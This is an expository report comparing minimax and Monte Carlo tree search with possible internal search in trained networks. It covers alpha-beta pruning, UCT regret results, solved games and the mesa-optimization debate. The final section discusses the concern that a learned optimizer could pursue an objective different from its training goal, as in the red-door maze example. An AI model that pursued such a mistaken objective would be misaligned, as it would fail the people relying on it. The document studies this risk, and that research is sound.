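# Minimax and Monte Carlo Tree Search as Reference Points for Search Inside Learned Systems

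## How minimax and Monte Carlo tree search choose a move

Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) are algorithms developed for board games. Both choose an action by working through what could happen after each option. Minimax goes back to the first designs for chess programs, around 1950, and a heavily refined version ran in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. MCTS came out of work on Go in 2006. DeepMind later combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

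The two algorithms are also clear examples of what search is. A minimax program is short, and a reader can point to the line that generates moves and the line that compares them. A trained neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A network that plays chess well might be searching, might have learned a very large stock of rules about which moves tend to be good, or might do some of each. Finding out which requires an exact description of search.

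### The tree of possible games

A search space (or configuration space) is the set of all candidates a search could examine. The candidates can be positions, plans or sequences of moves, and their number depends heavily on which of these is used. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions. But the players can fill the nine squares in up to 362,880 orders, many of which pass through the same positions.

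In a game tree, the nodes are positions and the branches are legal moves. The root is the current position, where a player must choose a move, and the leaves are nodes with nothing below them. The branching factor, b, is the average number of moves available at a node. Plaat puts it at about 35 in the middle of a chess game and about 200 in Go. The depth, d, is the number of moves looked ahead, measured in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so what chess players call a move, White's turn and Black's reply, is two plies. A tree that includes every move has b^d leaves, so it grows exponentially with depth.

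A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would need no judgement. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, and that working backwards from the final positions would show which. A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a player can judge a position by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With a rule like this, a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

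Nobody knows such a rule for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximate one, called an evaluation function. It scores how good a position is without playing any further. Shannon's example gives 200 points for the king, which outweighs everything else combined, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total from one's own. It also takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Shannon offered these last two values as rough estimates.

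An evaluation function is a heuristic, meaning a rule that goes from a situation to a judgement or action without examining the consequences. Pure search, the opposite extreme, generates and evaluates many candidates with little learned knowledge of which are good. Real game programs combine the two, and Shannon's example of a queen exchange shows why evaluation needs search. When White takes Black's queen, White is 9 points ahead until Black recaptures on the next ply. An evaluation function applied between the two captures gives a badly wrong number, and no reasonable adjustment of its weights will fix the error, but searching one ply further will. Search also needs evaluation, because without it the program would have to search to the end of the game before it had any results to compare.

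### Minimax

Minimax values a position on the assumption that each side plays its best reply, and it computes the values from the leaves upwards. The smallest useful example has two plies. A player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function, which measures everything from the first player's side, gives these numbers for the four resulting positions:

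| First player's move | Opponent's replies lead to | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 12 | 3 |
| B | 2 or 8 | 2 |

The opponent wants the number to be low, so they will pick the reply worth 3 after A and the reply worth 2 after B. A is therefore worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the first player plays A. The value of the root is max(min(3, 12), min(2, 8)) = max(3, 2) = 3.

The 12 under A doesn't affect the result, because the opponent would choose the other reply. The 8 under B doesn't affect it either, and a refinement called alpha-beta pruning would skip it. If the 8 were a 20, the average of the replies to B would rise to 11, above the 7.5 for A, but minimax would still play A.

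Shannon worked a slightly larger case by hand, with three moves for White and three replies to each. The lowest values among Black's replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first move. A deeper search alternates between maximum and minimum. For two moves by each side, it takes the maximum of the minimum of the maximum of the minimum of the evaluation function f. The order matters because the players choose in that order and each knows the other's previous move.

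A program does all this with one recursive function. At a leaf, the function returns the leaf's evaluation. At any other node, it calls itself on every child and returns the highest value if the first player is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. To stop the search before the end of the game, the programmer adds a counter that drops by one at each ply, and the program calls the evaluation function when the counter reaches zero.

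Minimax's answer can be no better than the evaluations at the leaves. Searching deeper rarely does harm in practice, but Plaat notes that a chain of maximum and minimum operations can magnify errors in the evaluations instead of smoothing them out. In some artificial games, deeper minimax searches choose worse moves, an effect known as search pathology or lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) reviews earlier research that found the effect strongest when the branching factor is high, the values of neighbouring positions have little to do with each other, and the evaluation function has few distinct values. Chess as a whole does not meet these conditions, though some parts of it do. So the gain from search depends on the game as well as on the algorithm.

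### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax was poorly suited to Go because the game has too many moves per position and programmers had no evaluation function that was both fast and good. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program for a small 9×9 board that judged a move by finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the results. The program played poorly, but better than random, and it contained no Go knowledge. The idea drew little interest until 2006, when Rémi Coulom combined such random games with a tree that grows during the search and named the method Monte Carlo tree search.

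For each node, MCTS stores how many times the search has passed through it and how many of those visits ended in a win. It repeats four steps, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times per decision.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program walks down the tree it has built so far. At each node it picks a child by a formula, until it comes to a node with a move that it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: it adds a node for that move.
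3. Simulation: from the new node it plays the game to the end, in the original version with random moves for both sides. This is a playout, or rollout. Its moves do not become part of the tree.
4. Backing up: it returns from the new node to the root by the same path, adding one visit to every node on the way and recording the result.

The first three rounds of a small example from Plaat show how the tree grows. The root has two moves, a and b. In the first round the program adds a, and the playout wins. In the second it adds b, and the playout loses. Both moves now have a record, so in the third round the program uses the formula to choose between them. It chooses a and adds a node one ply deeper, so the tree is now deeper under a than under b. After thousands of rounds, some lines are many plies deep while others end after one or two, whereas plain minimax searches every line to the same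 depth.

The usual selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in the same year, 2006. For each move i at a node it computes

$$\text{UCT}_i = \frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here w_i is the number of playouts through move i that ended in a win for the player choosing the move, and n_i is the number of visits to move i. N is the number of visits to the node above it, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The program follows the move with the highest score. The first term is the win rate so far, so it favours moves that have done well. The second term favours moves with few visits. It shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while the program tries others, so the search never permanently abandons a move.

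Take c = 1.414 and a node with 14 visits, shared between two moves. The first move has 6 wins in 10 visits and scores 0.60 + 0.73, about 1.33. The second has 2 wins in 4 visits and scores 0.50 + 1.15, about 1.65. The program tries the second move next, even though its win rate is lower, because four visits provide little evidence. If that playout is a loss, the second move has 2 wins in 5 visits and scores about 1.44, against 1.34 for the first, so the program tries it again. If the next playout is also a loss, the second move's score falls to about 1.29 and the program returns to the first move. With c = 0, the program would have stayed with the first move from the start.

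The value 1.414, the square root of 2, comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. The UCB1 rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / s) to each machine's average payout, where t counts all plays and s the plays of that machine. If payouts lie between 0 and 1 and come independently from a fixed distribution, the machine's true average exceeds this sum with a probability of at most t^−4. In a game tree, the payout distributions change because the program keeps changing its choices further down as results come in. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow for this drift with an adjustable constant, and they prove that the probability of picking the wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. In practice, programmers tune c by experiment.

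That proof matters because MCTS backs up win rates, whereas minimax backs up the value of the best reply, and an average can favour the wrong move. In the altered example above, with replies worth 2 and 20 under B, a program that sampled both replies equally often would choose B, and the opponent would then choose the reply worth 2. UCT avoids this by applying the same formula at the opponent's nodes, from the opponent's side. The reply worth 2 then gets most of the visits, and the average for B falls towards 2. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested this on random game trees, including trees with two moves per node and a depth of 20. Plain Monte Carlo sampling, which picks moves uniformly, levelled off at a substantial error rate, while UCT converged on the correct move after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta needed.

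But the guarantee depends on a sensible c. Nguyen and Ramanujan constructed games in which any inferior move by a player with a winning position gives up the win. They proved that UCT with a large enough c gets worse at these games the more it searches, even with a perfect evaluation function. A large c spreads the visits evenly over the tree, so the averages under good and bad moves become almost the same. The c in the proof is unrealistically large, running into the thousands for a search of 1,000 nodes, but their experiments suggest that UCT can have the same problem in a range of such games.

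When time runs out, the program must choose a move. Plaat recommends the move with the most visits, since a high win rate may come from only a few playouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári, like Nguyen and Ramanujan, choose the move with the highest average result.

### Where neural networks come in

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and it goes through the same number of layers however hard the position is.

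Game programs use a policy network to assign a probability to each move in a position, and a value network to estimate the expected result. One network can produce both outputs, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero steers its search with a variant of the UCT formula that uses the move probabilities (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026, *Minibal*). The value estimate replaces the random playout.

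A policy network can also play alone if we run a single forward pass and take the most probable move. No program outside the network generates future positions in this case, but something comparable may happen inside it. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of search by where they take place.

In external search, a program outside the network runs the search and calls the network for judgements. AlphaZero is the standard case. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on board games written as text and had an MCTS program call it. The program calculated its move probabilities from values the model supplied. In one version, the model also supplied the legal moves and the next position, which normally come from a program that contains the rules. This was still external search, because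 ordinary code kept the tree and the visit counts.

In written search, a model searches in the text it generates, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Schultz and colleagues also trained their model on minimax trees written out as text. These trees had two to five moves at each node and extended one to three plies beyond the model's own evaluation of the moves. Given a new position, the model wrote out such a tree and ended with its chosen move. Schultz and colleagues call this "internal search" because it uses no outside controller.

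From here on, this report reserves the term internal search (or implicit search) for a third possibility, a search-like computation that training has produced within the network's activations, with no written steps and no separate program controlling it. These kinds of search can also occur together. For example, an MCTS program might call a network that already does some search in every forward pass.

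The three kinds of search differ most in how researchers can study them. For external search, they can read the code and count the nodes. Written search records its tree in the text, although nobody can directly read the forward pass that produces each token. Internal search leaves no such record, so researchers have to reconstruct it from activations. They can use a probe, which is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the activations, or a causal intervention, which changes or removes part of the activations to see whether the output depends on that part.

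### Five operations

Minimax and MCTS differ in nearly every detail, yet one list of operations covers both.

| Operation | Minimax | MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | Every legal move, down to a set depth | One new move per round, where the formula leads |
| Predict their consequences | Apply the rules to get the next position | The same, in the tree and in the playout |
| Evaluate the results | Evaluation function at the leaves | Result of a playout, or a value network |
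| Pass the values back | Maximum and minimum in turn | Visit counts and average results |
| Select | Highest value at the root | Most visits, or highest average |

Other authors divide the list differently. Plaat compares algorithms by how they select, back up and evaluate, while Schultz and colleagues say their model must learn to evaluate, expand and back up by itself. Separating generation from prediction is useful when studying a network, because a network could do one without the other. For example, a policy network that gives high probabilities to four sensible moves has in some sense generated candidates, but it may hold no information about the positions those moves lead to.

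The rest of this report compares learned networks with these five operations. A network need not perform them in this order or in separate stages, and evidence that it performs one is not evidence that it performs the others.

Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present action, which is less than search requires. In the two-ply tree, a network looks ahead if its activations represent "A, then the reply worth 3" and it plays A because of that. If it never considers B, it has not compared alternatives, so it has not searched. A second network might weigh A against B as minimax does, and a third might have learned that A is usually right in positions of this type without representing any future moves or states. All three play A, so we cannot distinguish them by the move alone. Researchers disagree about how many of the five operations a process must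 include to count as search, but a process that follows a single line of play lacks the comparison between alternatives that both minimax and MCTS depend on.

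## What exhaustive search costs in time and memory

Comparing alternatives takes a lot of computation because every move has its own replies, and every reply has replies in turn. Minimax without refinements examines all of them down to a fixed depth. The full tree is so large that most of the history of game programming consists of attempts to examine fewer moves.

### How the tree grows

A tree with b moves at every node has b^d leaves after d plies, because each extra ply gives every leaf b children. With b = 35, the leaves make up about 97% of the tree's nodes.

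In chess, a search of 8 plies has 35^8 leaves, or about 2.25 trillion. A computer that evaluates 100 million positions a second would need about six and a quarter hours to evaluate them all. A search of 12 plies has about 3.4 × 10^18 leaves and would take the same computer about 1,070 years. Faster hardware adds little depth. A computer 35 times as fast can search one ply deeper in the same time, and one 1,000 times as fast can search almost two plies deeper.

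Shannon estimated the size of the complete chess game tree in his 1950 paper. He assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a typical game length of 40 moves by each side. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120 possible games. Playing through them at 100 million games a second would take 10^112 seconds.

The number of different chess positions is far smaller. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) puts it between 10^40 and 10^50. As in tic-tac-toe, many move orders lead to the same position, and the tree counts that position each time. A program that recognises repeated positions can avoid much of this work, but it needs memory to store them.

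### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value as minimax while examining fewer leaves. In the two-ply tree of the previous section, move A leads to 3 or 12 and move B leads to 2 or 8. The program evaluates both replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. It then evaluates the first reply to B and gets 2. The opponent can hold B to 2 or less, so B can't beat A whatever the other reply is worth. The program skips the 8 and plays A after three evaluations instead of four.

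In a deeper tree, the program tracks two bounds. Alpha is the value the first player can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the value the opponent can already limit the first player to. The program stops searching a node once its value is certain to fall outside these bounds, because one of the players would avoid that node.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had reached the 8 before the 2, it would have had to evaluate both. If it had started with B, it would have had to evaluate all four leaves, because neither reply to A is bad enough to rule A out.

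Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the best case. When the program always tries the best move first, the number of leaves it examines is

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. The two terms correspond to two facts that the program has to establish. To show that the first player can get at least a certain value, it needs only one good move at each of the first player's turns, but it must check every reply. To show that the opponent can prevent anything better, it must check every move by the first player, but it needs only one good reply to each. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts one. For the small tree it gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

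For chess, with b = 35 and 100 million leaves a second, the results are:

| Plies | Leaves without pruning | Time | Leaves with the best pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.015 seconds | 2,449 | 0.00002 seconds |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 6.3 hours | 3.0 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 1,070 years | 3.7 billion | 37 seconds |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 billion years | 4.5 trillion | 12.5 hours |

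Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach. With a few trillion leaves, it can search 8 plies without pruning and 16 with it. The work still grows exponentially, but each extra ply multiplies it by about 5.9 on average (the square root of 35) instead of 35.

No program can guarantee the best case, because a program that already knew the best move in every position would not need to search. Programs instead guess which moves are best and try those first. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes chips that generated captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the other moves in order of how central they were. *Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2021) uses another method, iterative deepening, in its experiments. The program searches to one ply, then two, then three, until time runs out, and at each position it starts with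 the move that came out best in the previous round. The repeated searches add a manageable amount of work. With perfect ordering, the searches from one to seven plies add a total of 1.7 million leaves to the 3.0 million of the eight-ply search.

With such methods, good game programs have reportedly searched trees within about 50% of the smallest possible size. So even a brute-force program needs heuristics to make its search feasible, and better guesses about which moves are good reduce the amount it has to search.

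### Memory

Minimax needs a lot of time but very little memory. It normally runs depth-first, meaning it follows one line to the end, backs up a ply, tries the next move, and discards everything below a node once it has that node's value. It only has to store the current line and the untried moves at each ply. In a 12-ply chess search, with about 35 legal moves per position, that is at most about 12 × 35 = 420 moves, however long the search runs.

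A program can use more memory to save time. A transposition table stores the values of positions the program has already searched, so it doesn't have to search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. Deep Blue used such a table for the upper levels of its tree, which it searched in software. The chips that searched the lowest levels had only a stack of moves, and Campbell and colleagues count the lack of a transposition table there as a limitation.

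A program builds an endgame database by starting from finished games and working backwards, storing the exact result of every position it reaches. Schaeffer and colleagues built one that covers every checkers position with ten pieces or fewer. It holds 39 trillion positions, and a specially written compression method fits them into 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. A program can then look up the result of any of these positions without searching.

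MCTS must store its tree because it uses the results of earlier rounds to choose where to search next. Each round adds a node, so memory use grows in proportion to search time. A three-minute search at Deep Blue's average speed would produce more than 22 billion nodes, although real MCTS programs run far fewer rounds than that. Some forms of minimax also keep the whole tree in a table. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe one called "unbounded minimax", which repeatedly extends whichever line currently has the best value for both sides. In general, a search that always moves to the most promising part of the tree has to store the rest, while a search in a fixed order can discard it. A search inside a neural network would have to hold its intermediate results in a fixed number of activations, so memory could limit it as well as time.

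### Hardness results and fixed boards

The figures so far are for particular algorithms, and a cleverer one might do much better. Complexity theorists have limited how much better by studying games on boards of any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as any other problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so generalised chess cannot be either.

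Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

These theorems concern boards that grow without limit. They set no minimum time for 8×8 chess, because the board has a finite number of positions and a big enough table would give the result of any of them in one lookup. Generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete too, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved the 8×8 game. For chess, the theorem rules out a fast and exact rule that works on every size of board, as the rule for Nim works for piles of any size. A strong policy network would need only a fast rule that is right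 in most positions players meet, which the theorem does not rule out.

Crasmaru (2026), in *Searching for Primes*, tested how a learned rule handles a puzzle that is hard in this sense. Solving the puzzle on an N × N board reveals the two prime factors of a number with 2N binary digits. No fast method for factoring large numbers of this kind is known, and RSA encryption depends on that. Crasmaru trained networks to imitate correct moves. On 8×8 boards, the network matched the correct move 97% of the time and solved 70% of the puzzles on its own. On 64×64 boards, it still matched 93% of the moves but solved no puzzles. On 12×12 boards, the network solved every puzzle when Crasmaru also gave it the final position to aim for.

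The hardness of factoring, which Crasmaru blames for the failures, cannot fully explain the results on the smaller boards. The best network solved only 5% of the 16×16 puzzles, even though a computer can find the factors in them by trying fewer than 7,000 primes. Small error rates also add up over a long solution. A player who is right on 95% of moves gets through 60 moves without a mistake in only about 5% of attempts. High accuracy on single moves is therefore weak evidence that a network can solve problems that require a long exact sequence.

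### What MCTS guarantees

The programmer can avoid exponential growth in MCTS's running time by limiting the number of rounds, but the search can still need an enormous number of rounds to find a good answer. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually settles on the right move. They also bounded its regret, the total reward the search gives up by following worse lines instead of the best one. In the long run, UCT's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

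Coquelin and Munos (2014), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, first presented in 2007, showed how long "in the long run" can be. Their example, now known as the D-chain, is a tree of D steps, and at each step the program can either stop or go on. With D = 20, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Going on to the end gives 1.

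Until the program has found that final reward, everything further along the corridor looks worse than stopping now, by at least 1/D. It goes on only when the exploration bonus for going on makes up the difference. In the version of UCT that Coquelin and Munos analyse, the bonus is √(2 ln p / n), where p is the number of visits to the current node and n is the number of times the program has gone on from it. The bonus reaches 1/D only if

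$$p \ge e^{\,n/(2D^2)}$$

Once n is large compared with D², the number of visits needed at one step is exponential in the number needed at the next. This holds at every step, so the exponentials are nested.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found and corrected an oversight in the original proofs for rewards between 0 and 1. After the correction, UCT's regret on the D-chain can still be a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D. They also extended the argument to the selection formula of AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero. For these programs, the regret can reach 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), where O(log D) is a term that grows no faster than the logarithm of D. Increasing the upper exponent from 5 to 6 raises the value of this double exponential from about 4 billion to about 2 × 10^19.

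Exhaustive search would do far better than UCT here. A tree with two moves per node and 20 plies has about a million leaves, and because the rewards in the D-chain are fixed, a program would need to read each leaf only once. UCT does badly because it chooses moves based on its early averages, which all favor the wrong moves in this tree.

Coquelin and Munos proposed safer variants with larger bonuses near the root. Their regret bounds avoid the tower of exponentials, but one still grows like 2.41^D, and the program samples both moves at the root almost equally for a time exponential in D. To do better, they had to assume that leaves in the same part of the tree have similar values, which lets the program dismiss a whole branch after a few samples. That assumption is a form of knowledge about the game, similar to what an evaluation function depends on.

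How much the worst case matters in real games is open to dispute. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, point out that such results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of rounds. Nguyen and Ramanujan add that the D-chain hides one good leaf among exponentially many bad ones. This cannot happen in the two-player setting they study, because a winning strategy there has to work against every reply, so there are exponentially many winning leaves. These are good reasons not to expect a D-chain in chess or Go. But the example does show that UCT's guarantee does not cover how well it plays after a realistic number of rounds.

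### Traps and lookahead pathology

MCTS can also miss shallow traps in tactical games, which are positions that the opponent can win by a short forced sequence. Earlier work reviewed by Nguyen and Ramanujan argued that UCT tends to misjudge such positions. Suppose a tempting chess move allows a forced checkmate three plies later. A 4-ply minimax search examines all 1.5 million lines and is certain to find it. An MCTS program with 10,000 rounds cannot try all 42,875 three-ply continuations of the tempting move. If most of those it tries look good, the move keeps a high average and the program may play it. Plaat describes this as the main difference between the two approaches, since minimax tries every move in case a harmless-looking one leads to an attack, while MCTS skips some moves by design.

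Nguyen and Ramanujan used the program Stockfish to measure how often a single move matters in chess. They took positions where the player to move had a winning option and counted how many of the other moves would give the opponent the advantage. In 40 to 50% of these positions, more than 90% of the other moves did. This probably overstates how much a wrong move matters, because they recorded only which side was ahead, so even a tiny change in the evaluation of a nearly level position could count as a reversal.

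The experiments used artificial games in which the proportion of inferior moves that give up the win could be set, and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 rounds on 500 games per setting. When every inferior move gave up the win, as in the proof, UCT chose the right move less often as the number of rounds increased, whatever the branching factor, exploration constant or evaluation function. At 90%, this happened mostly with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at 50% it had almost disappeared. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning had the same problem in these games once the proportion reached about 70%.

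In these artificial games, more exploration can make UCT's results worse, although researchers have suggested it as the remedy in the D-chain, where UCT explores too little. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that anyone using UCT plot its performance against the number of rounds before relying on it. They did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in any real game, and leave that question to future work.

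### What full search has achieved

Deep Blue shows how deep a very fast search could go in chess. The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In its longer searches during the match with Kasparov, it averaged 126 million positions a second, with a sustained maximum of 330 million. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

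At its average speed, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, too few to cover 7 plies without pruning. With the best possible pruning, 12 plies need 3.7 billion leaves and 13 need 66 billion, so the reported depth is roughly what the formula gives. The agreement is only rough because Deep Blue's count includes positions well beyond 12 plies. The designers wanted every line searched to some minimum depth to guard against simple errors, but they also wanted forcing sequences searched much further. They found that this selective search typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies, and they accepted this tradeoff.

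Deep Blue needed more than speed to beat Kasparov. The 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost 4–2. For the 1997 rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered the search good enough already and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, but since both the hardware and the evaluation function had changed, the result does not show how much each contributed.

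To solve a game, a program has to prove the result of perfect play, which is harder than beating the world champion because a program can do that and still make mistakes. In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers, which has 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw. They solved it "weakly", meaning they have a strategy that never loses from the starting position, but not the result of every position that could arise. The work began in 1989 and, at its peak in 1992, used more than 200 processors at once.

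Schaeffer and colleagues combined search with storage. One program searched forwards from the opening, while the ten-piece database supplied exact results for endgames. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces drops quickly and the search soon reaches positions in the database. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that storing every position instead would take about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. Searching without a database would mean examining about 10^21 positions, ten million times as many as the combined method, even with perfect pruning and other assumptions that they call unreasonably optimistic.

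Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. Takizawa (2023) claims a weak solution in *Othello is Solved*, also a draw. Takizawa started with the almost 3 million positions that have 50 empty squares and picked out 2,587 whose results together settle the game. To prove those results, Takizawa solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax on a computer cluster. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed over 1,300 years.

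The claim comes from a preprint by one author. Takizawa concedes that hardware errors are possible but argues that they are very unlikely to change the result, since most of the computation ran on error-correcting memory. The code and data are public, so others can check them.

The searches behind both proofs examined a tiny part of the space, about one position in 5 million for checkers and one in 6 or 7 billion for Othello. Much of the work on Othello still went into positions where Edax's evaluation already gave one side a clear lead. A player would dismiss such positions, but a proof has to include them because the evaluation might be wrong. Takizawa suspects that it often was wrong in strange positions that rarely come up in real games.

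Chess remains unsolved. Its number of positions is roughly the square of that in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without some new technology. Takizawa suggests it might be the next big game to be solved, but thinks this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

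## Arguments for and against expecting search inside trained networks

The proofs for checkers and Othello took years of computing. A trained network can choose a chess move in one forward pass, which takes a fraction of a second, so it cannot be searching on that scale. It could still be running a much smaller search, and since 2019 AI safety researchers have argued about whether training would tend to produce one. Most of the argument took place in essays and comment threads on the related websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It relies on reasoning about how training works, with few experiments. Minimax and MCTS became its reference points because nearly everyone agrees that they are search.

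### The compression argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A minimax program fits this definition because it searches over moves and uses its evaluation function as the objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on what happens inside a system, good results alone cannot show that the system is an optimizer. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and called the paper's definition "very mechanistic".

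Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, adjusting them in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Hubinger and colleagues asked when it would produce a network that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They were concerned about safety, because such a network's own objective could differ from the one it was trained on. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network that looks for red things will do as well in training as one that looks for doors, but not in a maze with blue doors.

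The compression argument for expecting search is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and search can be a simple solution. A full list of good moves for every chess position would be enormous, but a program that finds good moves by searching is short. Similarly, turn-by-turn directions through one long maze may take more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a network that solves any maze even though it was trained on only one.

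They also argued that search pays off when a network meets many different situations. Suppose a task has N versions and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Building a network that does x bits of its own searching costs f(x) of that budget, and the rest is spread over the N versions. Training should then favour the x that maximises

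$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P = 100,000 and each bit of internal search uses up 200 bits of training. With 100 versions, a network that does no search gets 1,000 bits of tuning for each version, while one that does 100 bits of search gets 800 bits of tuning plus the 100 bits of search, for a total of 900. With 1,000 versions, the totals are 100 and 180, so the searching network is ahead. At this rate, search gives the higher total once there are more than 200 versions.

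Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful assumption is that each version needs a completely different policy. A rule such as "don't leave the queen where a pawn can take it" helps in a huge number of positions, so training does not have to be split among them.

Their best-known suggestion is that if a deep Q-network (DQN) could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to "internally perform something like a tree search". A DQN learns to estimate the value of each available action and has no external search. They add in a footnote that this assumes reasonable limits on the network's computation, since a big enough network could store the answers.

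The paper also gives several reasons to expect no search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Gradient descent needs a path along which nearly every step improves the results, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. Any pressure to compute quickly should favour heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues also conjectured that the smallest circuit for solving a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, adds that a network trained together with a hand-written MCTS program may need less internal search.

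### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that the compression argument uses the wrong measure. A program's length does not determine how long it takes to run. Bogosort, which may be the shortest sorting program, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. A list of ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this preference leads them to expect search where training would not produce it.

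Gradient descent, by contrast, looks for the weights that give the best results in a network whose size the designers have fixed in advance. Vendrov gives the example of a computation limited to 50 sequential steps, each with up to 100 million multiply-adds, and 100 kilobytes for storing intermediate results. Any of this capacity used to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy directly. A shorter description brings the network little benefit, so Vendrov expects something closer to "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

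The objection covers only search in a fairly strict sense, where a process evaluates a number of candidates and then returns the best. Vendrov also made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. In these domains, search takes little or no more computation than heuristics, so a preference for simple solutions could result in search.

There was no agreement on how strongly gradient descent prefers simplicity, or what kind of simplicity it prefers. In the comments, one reader argued that simple behaviours correspond to more of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that training favours functions with a small norm, a measure of size, which is different from having a short description. For example, a network consisting of a single random table of numbers would usually have no description shorter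 than the table itself.

The two sides agree on one difference between evolution and gradient descent. DNA has to specify a brain indirectly and in little space, which could favour compact general methods. Hubinger and colleagues and Vendrov both observe that gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck. A commenter on *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) suggested another difference, but did not consider it a polished theory. Evolution tests a random mutation over a whole lifetime, which rewards abilities that are useful in many situations, while gradient descent tunes each weight to individual examples and may therefore pick up local patterns.

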